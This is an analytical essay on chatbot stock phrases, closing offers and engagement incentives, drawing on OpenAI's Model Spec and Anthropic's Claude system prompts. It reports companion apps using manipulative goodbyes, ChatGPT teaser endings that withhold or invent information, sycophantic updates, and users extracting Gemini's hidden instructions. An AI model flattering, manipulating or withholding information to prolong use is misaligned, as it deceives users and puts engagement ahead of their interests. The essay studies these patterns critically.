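The experiment doesn't show that closing offers caused the gains. Irvine and colleagues measured what users did after a reply, not how the reply was worded, and livelier stories or more questions could have kept people writing. Selecting for conversation length also doesn't necessarily lead to manipulative goodbyes. Two years later, De Freitas and colleagues found such goodbyes in five apps, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its models may have changed by then.

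### The figures OpenAI watches

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it regards their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

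For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that its own staff had found too focused on keeping conversations going. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

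The public statement and the reported goals are compatible. The daily active users figure counts people, so a user who asks one question and one who asks fifty both count once. A closing offer that lengthens a visit raises that figure only if it also makes the user more likely to return.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want users to return. It missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and was struggling to keep subscribers. These pressures make it plausible that the company would favour a version of ChatGPT that prolonged conversations if it also brought users back, but they don't show that OpenAI wanted closing offers in particular.

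A high return rate doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already lonely or distressed may have turned to it more often.

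### Meta's chatbots that write first

Meta's documented intent is clearer. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* summarises a Business Insider investigation of "Project Omni", which trained customisable chatbots to contact users about earlier conversations. According to guidelines seen by Business Insider, the project would provide value for users and ultimately "help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

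The Decoder reported that under Project Omni, Meta's chatbots could message a user first only if the user had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could send just one follow-up. These limits make the project hard to compare with an app that sends a notification every morning, but its aim of bringing people back is explicit.

More conversation can also help Meta's advertising business. Fortune (2025) described a change that October as the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of that business. Mark Zuckerberg had said the company's assistant would eventually earn money through advertising or subscriptions. If a company can use chats to choose advertisements, an extra message may benefit the company even when it doesn't help the user.

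An unprompted message, however, interrupts someone who has left, while a closing offer comes at the end of an answer the user requested. The guidelines show that Meta designed unprompted messages partly for retention, but they don't establish why its assistant, or any other company's, ends a reply with a question.

### Teaser endings

Unlike an ordinary closing offer, a teaser ending hides what users will get if they accept. In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit began sharing examples, several of which appear in MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. One user had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy, layered haircut. The reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, especially for the user's type of hair, but it didn't name the mistake.

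This teaser is hard to defend as help. A mistake that could ruin the haircut belonged in the answer, and the user had no reason to ask about one that didn't matter. "Would you like a list of common mistakes?" would have let the user decide without the suspense. The best reason to expect the teaser to prolong conversations is that it relies on the same gap in knowledge as "one more thing" in the companion experiment.

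A chatbot that closes by offering to reveal a secret may not have one to reveal. A model writes one token at a time, so it can mention a mistake, for example, before it has produced any text that identifies one. When the user asks, it then has to write something that fits the offer.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from that March by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that these endings probably come from ChatGPT's system prompt. Some people had thought ChatGPT learned them in training because they kept users talking. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 models gave no teasers in 450 replies to "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to draw them in ChatGPT. Eight models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave none in 864 replies to more varied questions.

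When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. For the yard question, that is 3/450, or about 0.7%. The models could still have produced teasers under those conditions, but only rarely.

The researcher also noticed that teasers appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time and then vanished from all of them. A change to a shared system prompt would explain this more easily than separate training runs. But the test didn't include ChatGPT's actual system prompt, so the researcher couldn't identify the instruction responsible.

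Ordinary offers were a different matter. They were common in the same test, even though the models had no system prompt.

| Model | Replies tested | Replies that offered more work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
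| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

Some of these samples are small. The 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 is six replies out of 33, with a margin of error of about 13 points. But the gap between Google's models and OpenAI's two small ones is far too large to be due to chance. No system prompt included instructions to make these offers, so they must have come from training.

However, the table provides weak evidence against a commercial motive. If OpenAI had trained its models to make closing offers mainly to keep ChatGPT users, one might expect the model named for chat to make the most. GPT-5.3 Chat made them in 19% of its replies, much less often than the two small models. This evidence is weak because the models may also differ in generation and in the kinds of example answers they learned from.

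Even if a system prompt caused the teasers, that wouldn't prove that OpenAI wanted them. An instruction to suggest a useful next step could produce cliffhangers that its writer never intended, and the researcher thought the effect was probably unexpected. OpenAI's internal discussion of the instruction would be much better evidence of its intent than the wording of the replies.

Users still complained about ordinary offers after the teasers had gone. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum about GPT-5.6, a user objected that ChatGPT kept suggesting next steps despite custom instructions not to, and asked OpenAI for a setting that would reliably turn off all such suggestions. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but an offer plainly doesn't serve a user who has already declined all offers.

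### What users can gain from an offer

A chatbot can use closing offers to tell people about abilities they wouldn't think to ask for. Someone who pastes in a table of household expenses may not know that the chatbot can turn it into a chart, and can learn this from one sentence. In the trial with American family doctors, asking patients about "something else" helped in a similar way, but those patients already had other concerns, and the doctors asked once per visit rather than after every answer.

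An offer can also keep the first answer short. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the basic answer takes 60 words. Advice on peeling and storage would take another 200, but only 30% of users want it. The chatbot can give everyone all 260 words, or it can give the basic answer with a ten-word offer:

**60 + 10 + (0.30 × 200) = 130 words per user, on average**

The offer halves the amount of text the average user receives. It also raises the average number of user messages from 1 to 1.3, because 30% of users write back to accept. A company's message count could therefore rise by 30% while its users spend less time reading. Users don't save that time if the chatbot gives the full 260 words and then adds an offer.

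Extra messages also cost the company money, because the chatbot has to process the conversation again for every reply. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee doesn't pay more for another answer, so the company profits most from subscribers who keep paying but rarely ask anything.

But cost doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since companies will pay for computing if it keeps customers. Chai generated four drafts for each reply. Irvine and colleagues found that generating eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9% but doubled the computing cost, and they stayed with four. A company with an assistant could make a similar calculation about closing offers, and the answer would depend on whether it earned money from subscriptions or advertising.

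### Laws against praise and pressure to stay

Some American states have begun to regulate these techniques in companion chatbots, mainly to protect minors. Washington's law is the most relevant to stock phrases. The state legislature's bill, *ESHB 2225*, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. Its examples include reminders to return for emotional support and excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a summary of the enacted version by the law firm Hunton, also lists simulated distress, loneliness and guilt.

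Oregon's law bars chatbots from simulating distress when a minor tries to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's earlier law requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break but has no comparable ban on engagement techniques. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Whether state chatbot laws cover a general assistant depends on how each state defines a companion. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California and Washington define one by what a system can do, such as sustain a relationship across several conversations, which could include tutors and assistants. Oregon defines one by what the system actually does, and one of the behaviours it requires is asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. "How are you feeling about the move?" might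 count, but "Would you like a packing list?" would not.

An ordinary closing offer would probably be legal even where these laws apply. Washington's ban concerns techniques that begin or prolong an emotional relationship, which might include repeated, effusive praise of a lonely teenager but not an offer of egg recipes.

The wording will be difficult to apply. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objected that "excessive praise" is a subjective standard that would leave companies guessing. The research on excessive praise partly supports this objection, since two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately about which compliments were excessive. The words "designed to" are also difficult to apply because they seem to require evidence of why the chatbot praised the user. A transcript can show that a chatbot called a fourteen-year-old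 brilliant in every reply, but proving the purpose of the praise may require the operator's training instructions or test results.

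## What do published behaviour rules say about these phrases?

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages stock phrases that are generic or badly timed, but it doesn't ban them. Several of its examples of good replies open with "Of course!" or end with an offer to do more. In Anthropic's constitution, the test for flattery and reliance is whether they serve the user's interests. Google, xAI and Meta have published less about flattery or reliance.

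Published behaviour rules are usually the best public evidence of what a developer says it wants, but they are weaker evidence of what it rewards in training.

### OpenAI's main rules

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives its rules different levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). A user or developer can override a "user-level" rule only with an explicit instruction, but context alone can override a "guideline". For example, the default tone is professional, but a user who opens with "yooooooooo" has implicitly asked for a different tone, and the approved reply is "Yo! What's up?"

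In its user-level rule against sycophancy, OpenAI tells the assistant to help users, not "flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user states an opinion. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that "doles out praise".

The rule still allows praise. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Both the approved reply and the rejected one compliment it. The approved reply calls it "unique and evocative", but also suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects the other reply because it never mentions the pattern.

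Under a separate guideline, the assistant should avoid "clichéd phrases that do not add to the clarity of communication". On a plain reading, that covers "Great question!" Another guideline, on length, lists specific kinds of filler, namely excessive hedging, disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that the assistant is an AI, with sample wording such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". The list doesn't include praise or compliance openers.

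The October rule on questions comes closest to addressing Systrom's complaint about engagement. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask relevant, specific questions to help it adapt to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". Compliance is hard to check from a transcript because the rule concerns a question's purpose. "Are you making the eggs for a salad?" could help the chatbot give better advice, prolong the conversation, or do both.

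Another guideline encourages closing offers. When the assistant is talking to a person, OpenAI wants it to ask whether the problem is solved or whether the user would like more detail. A model that follows this guideline could end many replies with "Would you like more detail?"

OpenAI also forbids the model from pursuing revenue for the company. This rule has the highest level of authority, so no user or developer can override it. In the rule's example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the assistant should explain that the free one may be enough. The rule mentions revenue and upselling but not time spent in the app. It governs the model's goals, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI's staff from choosing between two versions of ChatGPT by how many users came back.

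### How the rules have changed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 11 April 2025 already contained the same rule against sycophancy, word for word. Publishing the rule was not enough to prevent the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released later that month and then withdrew.

The rules on questions changed more. In April, OpenAI encouraged follow-up questions in casual conversation, but told the assistant to "limit follow-ups to necessary clarifications" when a user wanted help with a task. The October text has the rule about purpose instead of that limit.

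The April and October versions can give different results. Once a chatbot has explained how long to boil an egg, it needs no clarification, so the April limit would exclude a question about salad, while the October rule would allow it if the answer might improve the advice. The October rule sounds stricter about engagement but leaves more room for questions after a finished task. However, OpenAI raised its rules on conversational questions from guidelines to user level, so context alone can no longer override them.

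The change probably dates from 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update on that day expanded the principles and examples for the assistant's default personality.

Closing offers also became more common in the approved refusals. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February, the approved reply to a request for the full text of a copyrighted book was "Sorry, I can't help with that." The April version limited most refusals to one sentence. In September, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completion, in which the assistant declines the forbidden part and helps with the rest. By October, the approved reply to the same book request also offered a plot summary, a character list or an analysis of the themes.

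These offers are easier to justify than an offer of recipes after a complete answer about eggs, because the user hasn't received what they asked for and may not know what the assistant can provide instead.

The latest update in OpenAI's notes, dated 18 August 2026, covers relationships between chatbots and teenagers, adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises. The last change could be relevant to sycophancy, for example when a user wrongly believes that eggs cook faster up a mountain. OpenAI's summary mentions no change to the rules on openers or closing offers, though it refers to other small changes.

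### The same words can be right or wrong

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies, which it labels as compliant or as violations. Some contain nearly identical stock phrases, yet it labels them differently.

| Situation | Stock frame | Verdict in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The user says thank you | "Anything else I can help you with?" | Approved |
| The user says thank you and goodbye | "Is there anything else I can help you with?" | Rejected |
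| A developer wants only code, with no formatting | "Sure!" | Rejected |
| The same request without the ban on formatting | "Sure!" | Approved |
| The user asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder | "Would you like more information on either?" | Approved |
| The user asks how apps agree on encryption keys | "Would you like me to outline the steps?" | Rejected |

The first two verdicts depend on timing. A user's thanks may end a topic without ending the conversation, so OpenAI approves of then asking whether the user needs anything else. It calls the same question "oblivious to user intent" when it follows a goodbye. The manipulative companion apps broke this rule much more seriously.

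OpenAI also tells the assistant not to be the first to end the conversation, and to avoid endings such as "Enjoy!" until the user has signalled that they are leaving. An example from April involved a user who planned to watch a film that evening. The approved reply asked whether they had picked one, and the rejected reply told them to have fun.

Schegloff and Sacks' work on sudden goodbyes suggests that politeness is one reason for this rule, but the rule also favours replies that invite another message. It might discourage "I hope this helps", which sounds more final than a closing offer, although OpenAI doesn't mention that phrase.

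The two verdicts on "Sure!" depend on who receives the reply. The developer in the example wants an HTML form and may be inserting the output straight into a file, where an extra word could break the page. If the developer hadn't banned formatting, OpenAI would prefer the reply with "Sure!" and reject the one with bare code. But the "Sure!" reply also puts the code in a properly formatted block, so the preference may have little to do with the greeting.

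### Approved replies contain plenty of openers

Some of the replies OpenAI approves begin with the phrases that users complain about. One begins with "Of course!" before help with algebra, and another with "Absolutely!" before a question about what food the user likes. The reply to a user who asks whether the assistant is conscious begins with "It's a good question!"

Another approved reply opens with "Good question!" The assistant had told a user that there is nothing wrong with reading erotica, and the user asked why it won't write any. The compliment is arguably deserved, since the user noticed an apparent inconsistency.

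Some replies that OpenAI rejects also contain openers, but OpenAI objects to what follows them. One reply begins with "Certainly!" and gives a student the solution when the developer had asked for hints. In another, the assistant says "Sure!" and starts deleting a user's emails without checking which ones to delete.

The openers therefore seem incidental to most of these examples. The algebra example, for instance, is about unwanted personal remarks. In the rejected reply, the assistant notices a television in the background and suggests turning it off. Whoever wrote "Of course!" in the approved version may simply have been making it sound like a normal chatbot.

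OpenAI tells the assistant not to pretend to have feelings, but one reply it approves is harder to reconcile with that rule. When a user calls the assistant their favourite AI, the approved reply says that this "means a lot" and that the assistant looks forward to many more conversations. OpenAI rejects an alternative that ends with "Let me know if you need anything", but the reason it gives is that the reply deflects the compliment.

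### OpenAI's treatment of generic offers

The October version has three examples in which a generic offer appears in a rejected reply and a question appears in the approved one:

- A new birdwatcher describes some small, quick birds. The rejected reply ends by offering to identify other birds. The approved reply asks whether these ones were near trees, bushes or feeders.
- A user asks how apps agree on encryption keys. The rejected reply offers to outline the steps. The approved reply asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a tool such as Wireshark.
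- A user marvels at the planets' orbits. The rejected reply offers to explain the science more clearly. The approved reply asks whether the user wonders about other aspects of astronomy.

OpenAI calls the first rejected reply transactional, the second dry and the third detached. The offers in these replies probably contribute to that impression, but OpenAI doesn't single them out or say it rejected them for being generic.

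The replacements also differ in how useful they are. The question about trees and feeders is a clarifying question, because the answer would help identify the birds. The question about Wireshark is specific but unnecessary. The question about astronomy is about as generic as the offer it replaces, and seems more likely to keep the conversation going than to help the assistant tailor it.

Outside these examples, generic offers are often fine. A list of colleges in Rochester, New York, ends by inviting the user to ask for more information, or to say if they meant a different Rochester. The second part is useful because it shows the user an assumption they can correct. An approved spoken answer about the First World War ends with "If you like, I can dive deeper into any of those factors."

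The rules for voice conversations are stricter about follow-up questions. OpenAI says that a clear, self-contained question should usually get a direct answer without one. In its example, the assistant compares humans with chimpanzees and then asks what the user likes best about chimpanzees, which OpenAI calls unhelpful. But when someone asks aloud for help planning a birthday party, the assistant should give a short overview and offer a detailed list, because a long list is tiresome to listen to.

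### What the rules mean for the egg reply

OpenAI's position is roughly that a stock phrase should suit the moment and the recipient, and a question should serve the user. Opening an answer about boiling eggs with "Great question!" would probably break its guideline on clichés. It might also break its honesty rule, which forbids even white lies told to make someone feel better, since praising a dull question could count as one. But OpenAI approves some uses of "good question", which suggests that it doesn't apply either rule strictly to openers.

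"Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use boiled eggs?" would probably be allowed in a text conversation because it is relevant, fairly specific and easy to ignore. If the user had asked aloud, the rule on self-contained questions would count against it. It would be plainly wrong if the user had already said goodbye.

A teaser ending is much harder to defend. OpenAI tells the assistant not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and lists concealing relevant facts as a way of steering people. The teaser about the wolf cut breaks the rule against withholding information if the assistant knew of a mistake, and the rule against lying if it didn't.

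However, the rules mostly apply to one reply at a time, while Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic partly by its repetition. Under the guideline on length, one apology per context is enough, but compliments and offers have no similar limit. A chatbot could end a hundred answers with "Would you like more information?", and each might be acceptable on its own.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on explanation and judgment than on graded sample replies, and it treats flattery as harmful to the person who receives it. Claude should give honest assessments instead of empty validation, and it shouldn't tell white lies.

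The constitution deals more directly with engagement than the Model Spec does. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. The constitution compares the right kind of engagement to the appeal of a trusted person who cares about us, whom we go back to because they improve our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably depend on Claude for that, but a user who has said they want to become a better programmer may also need an explanation.

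By this standard, an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list is fine if the user would welcome it, but repeated offers to someone who keeps declining them are not. Reasonable people could disagree about a single unrequested offer, and the constitution would help them less than OpenAI's examples would. Anthropic has put its instructions about particular openers in Claude's system prompts instead.

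OpenAI has a partly similar rule, which forbids the assistant from forming any kind of relationship with users that weakens their ability or desire to connect with other people. That would cover a chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to give up on their friends, but not most closing offers, which can waste a user's time without affecting their relationships.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app mainly cover harmful content and include little about conversational habits. More specific instructions, which users said they had extracted from Gemini in late 2025, tell the model to finish, where relevant, with one useful next step it could take for the user, and suggest the wording "Would you like me to...". Google hasn't published these instructions, so they may not be genuine or complete.

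The leak would fit the earlier test of models without system prompts, in which Gemini models seldom offered to do more work. If closing offers are much more common in the Gemini app, an instruction like the leaked one would be a natural explanation. That explanation would mean that Google had asked for the offers, though not necessarily to increase usage.

xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, since May 2025. These are more direct evidence than a statement of principles, though they can't reveal what xAI rewarded in training.

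Meta published a suggested system prompt with its Llama 4 models in 2025. In it, Meta instructed the model to avoid phrases including "it's important to" and "Remember..." because they can sound superior. This shows that a developer can write a rule against exact wording, but Meta's list was aimed at lecturing, so a model could follow it and still open with "Great question!"

### Whether models follow the rules

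*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules. It turned the rules into more than 100 testable statements, generated prompts for each one, and used language models to judge the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers. The researchers considered this a minimal test, because a company's models should at least follow its own rules when its own models do the judging.

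That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure the rate of flattery or of unnecessary offers. Using AI judges is also a particular problem for this subject, because language models usually chose the more flattering answer in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. A judge with that preference might overlook praise that a person would find excessive, even when given the rule.

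OpenAI has since developed its own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They describe the Spec as a "north star". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the same day, likewise calls it partly a description and partly a target. A chatbot that breaks a rule may therefore be falling short of a goal that OpenAI is still working towards.

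Users can't infer from even perfect compliance how often they will see stock phrases. Suppose one model ends 5% of its replies with a relevant offer and another ends 80% that way. If each offer is acceptable in context, both models could pass every test, though the second would be much more tiresome to use. Measuring that difference requires counting how often the phrases appear.

### Could the approved examples teach the habit?

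OpenAI's approved replies may encourage the habits that its rules discourage. This is an inference that no published experiment has tested. OpenAI says that it trains its models towards the Model Spec and evaluates them against it, but that doesn't show whether it trains them on the sample replies.

A model trained on example replies could learn their incidental wording along with the intended lesson. An approved reply that begins "Of course!" and asks what algebra problem the user is working on is meant to teach the model not to make personal remarks. But a model that learns to predict the whole reply also learns to begin with "Of course!" The rule against clichés can't prevent this if the examples contradict it.

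The sample replies could also affect training through grading. Suppose a person or an AI system uses the Model Spec to compare two correct answers, one of which ends with "Would you like more information?" The Model Spec has the same sentence in an approved reply and a guideline that encourages offers of more detail, so the grader has little reason to mark the answer down and might even prefer it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, training can turn a small preference into a strong habit.

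Any such effect is probably modest. The Model Spec contains at most a few hundred sample replies, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct learned from millions of example answers. Lin and colleagues also found these habits in fine-tuned models in 2023, before OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. The Model Spec's sample replies may contain these phrases because their writers were already used to how chatbots talk.

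Grading seems the more likely route, because one set of rules can affect the scores of a very large number of replies. OpenAI could test this by removing unnecessary openers and offers from the document's approved examples, training one model with the original and another with the edited version, and counting the phrases in each model's replies. If the counts were the same, the examples would be harmless. If the model trained with the edited version used fewer of the phrases, OpenAI could reduce the habit by editing the document.

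## Did Anthropic's instructions against stock openers change Claude?

The instructions probably did change Claude, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much. Since July 2024, Anthropic has used Claude's system prompts to tell it to avoid first "Certainly!", then rote phrases in general, then praise for the user's question, and later any attempt to keep a user who wants to leave. Anthropic dropped some of these instructions when it released a new model.

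Anthropic dates the prompts it publishes, so outsiders can follow the changes line by line. The archive, *System Prompts*, runs from July 2024 to April 2026 and covers Claude's website and mobile apps. The prompts don't apply to the API, which programmers and other companies use to run Claude in their own software.

The public record of Claude's instructions is incomplete. According to Anthropic's current index page, *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The apps also seem to add instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude about a feature that the published prompt didn't mention, and Claude described extra blocks of text for features such as memory and search. If an instruction appears in the archive,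 Anthropic therefore gave it to Claude in some chats, but it may remain in an unpublished version after it is removed from the archive.

### What Anthropic told Claude

Anthropic offers Claude in several tiers. Haiku is the fastest, Sonnet is for everyday use, Opus is for harder work, and Fable is above Opus. The table lists the main instructions about stock phrases and questions.

| Date of prompt | Model | Openers and set phrases | Questions and offers |
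|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Avoid fillers such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!" | Offer to elaborate, and offer to explain code |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | Avoid rote words and phrases | Ask at most one follow-up question, and offer to elaborate |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No rule | Ask at most one short question, and offer to explain code |
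| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Never open by praising a question, idea or observation | Try to ask at most one question |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No rule | Try to ask at most one question |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Never thank people merely for reaching out | Never ask people to keep talking |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No rule | Don't try to elicit another turn from a user who is ready to stop |
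| 9 November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Avoid stock phrases such as "worth noting" | Ask at most one question, and let users leave |

In the July 2024 prompt, Anthropic listed five fillers: "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". It then singled out "Certainly", telling Claude not to start a reply with it "in any way". Such a specific instruction suggests that Anthropic's staff had seen Claude overuse the word.

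In the same prompt, Anthropic also asked for closing offers. It told Claude to answer concisely and offer to elaborate, and to ask after writing code whether the user wanted an explanation. Both offers kept the first answer short, like the ten-word offer of advice on peeling and storing eggs. Some of Claude's closing offers in 2024 therefore followed Anthropic's instructions, so not all of them were accidents of training.

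In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of the model and replaced the list of fillers with a broader rule against "rote words or phrases". Claude can recognise "Certainly!" from the word alone, but the broader rule is harder to follow because phrases become rote through repetition, and Claude can detect repetition only within the current conversation.

The October prompt also banned a new group of openers, remarks about Claude's own directness or honesty such as "I aim to be direct" and "I need to be honest". Anthropic's staff had apparently found that the new version of Claude had a different habit from the old one.

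The May 2025 rule was the strictest. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4 never to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective", but to skip the flattery and respond directly. The rule excluded even deserved praise, so Claude couldn't have opened with "Great question!" for the user who reasoned that eggs would cook faster up a mountain. However, it applied only to the start of a reply and didn't mention compliance openers, so "Certainly!" was no longer explicitly forbidden.

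That prompt also required a closing offer when someone seemed to have bad intentions. Claude was to decline briefly and then ask if it could help with anything else.

### When the praise rule disappeared

*Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an AI-generated analysis, reports that Anthropic removed the praise rule from Sonnet's system prompt in September 2025 and from Opus's that November. The person who published the analysis had not checked most of its findings.

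Anthropic's archive confirms both dates, but the rule was "lost" only in the sense that Anthropic left it out of the first prompts for two new models, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The archive's last prompt for the older Opus 4.1 still includes the rule. Someone who switched from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 that autumn therefore changed both the model and the instructions. An Anthropic page from October 2025 shows that Haiku 4.5 also started without the rule.

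The analysis is less reliable on other points. It dates the rule against filler phrases to September 2024, but the rule was already in the July prompt. It also describes a ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as unique to Sonnet, but Anthropic had put the same ban in the Opus 4.6 prompt on 5 February 2026, twelve days before adding it to Sonnet's.

The analysis is right about Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote in the model's prompt that Claude doesn't want to encourage continued engagement, never thanks people merely for reaching out and never asks them to keep talking. It also told Claude to avoid repeating that it is willing to continue. Read literally, that last rule covers "Let me know if you need anything else." But Anthropic put the passage under user wellbeing, after instructions about users in crisis. It was probably thinking of people who might come to depend on Claude,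 and may not have meant to rule out everyday offers, such as an offer to suggest egg recipes.

The Opus 4.7 rule is narrower and applies only when a user has indicated that they are ready to end the conversation. Claude must then not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn". The rule would forbid the manipulative goodbyes of companion apps but allow a closing offer after an ordinary answer.

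### The newest prompts

Claude Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 in September 2026 with a different prompt. According to a summary Willison published, Anthropic dropped the rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting more conversation and repeating Claude's willingness to talk. An OpenAI model wrote the summary by comparing the two prompts, because Willison didn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions impartially.

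In its prompts for Opus 5, Anthropic kept a rule against eliciting another turn from a user who is ready to stop. The rule appears in the versions from 30 October and 9 November, which are included in English in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of the documentation. In both versions, Anthropic also tells Claude to ask no more than one question per reply, write plainly, and avoid stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". Neither example is an opener or a closing offer, and the November prompt does not ban opening with praise.

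In the November prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to engage in "authentic conversation", in part by asking specific and relevant questions and showing curiosity. This instruction repeats wording from the October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like OpenAI in its published rules, Anthropic seems to object to generic questions and to pressuring users who are leaving, but not to follow-up questions in general.

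### What a missing line can mean

An instruction against a phrase usually means the developer saw the habit and disliked it. Its removal is harder to interpret. The most encouraging explanation is that Anthropic trained the habit out of the next model and no longer needed the instruction. Anthropic may instead have decided that the habit mattered less than other problems, or found that the instruction didn't work or made replies worse in some other way.

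An instruction could also disappear because the developer wanted a shorter prompt, even though the model still had the habit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic shortened its coding tool's prompt because its newest models work better with fewer instructions. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that examples tend to constrain these models. Breunig (2026) likewise writes in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that prompts have to adapt as models and products change.

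When Anthropic removed the praise rule, it also restructured the prompt and left out several other instructions. In Opus 4.1's prompt, Anthropic had told Claude to evaluate claims critically instead of automatically agreeing with or praising them, and to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, since users make mistakes too. Sonnet 4.5's prompt contained neither instruction. Anthropic almost certainly still cared whether Claude agreed with false claims, so it probably expected training to handle at least some of this. But Anthropic gave no reason in the prompt, and an inference from missing instructions doesn't settle why it removed the praise rule.

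Even if training did replace the rule, it didn't eliminate excessive praise. Sonnet 4.6 came out after Anthropic had dropped the rule, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 18.6% of its replies, though not necessarily at the start. They didn't test Sonnet 4, so we can't tell from their results whether Sonnet 4.6 was an improvement.

Claude's remarks about its own honesty show that a habit can persist after Anthropic removes the rule against it. In October 2024, Anthropic banned openers such as "I need to be honest". The prompt for Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 had no such ban. A year later, Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to avoid "honestly". It left that instruction out of the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026 but restored it in the prompts for Opus 5, with the explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous".

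Anthropic has addressed much the same habit at least three times in two years. The habit may have faded in some models and returned in others, or it may have been there throughout while Anthropic only sometimes included an instruction against it in the prompt. Either way, the lack of an instruction is poor evidence that the habit has gone.

### "Certainly!" after the ban

Users reported that Claude kept saying "Certainly!" despite the 2024 instruction. These reports show that the ban sometimes failed, but not whether it made the word less common. Even if the ban cut the share of replies that began with "Certainly!" from 40% to 5%, a user who received 20 replies would still have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Users who knew about the ban would notice each failure, but not the replies that began some other way.

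Some of the complaints may also have come from people using Claude through the API or another company's product, where the ban didn't apply.

There is a little evidence that Claude used "Certainly!" less often than ChatGPT did, since the word helped Sun and colleagues tell GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models. But their comparison can't separate the effect of a system prompt from that of training.

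### "You're absolutely right!"

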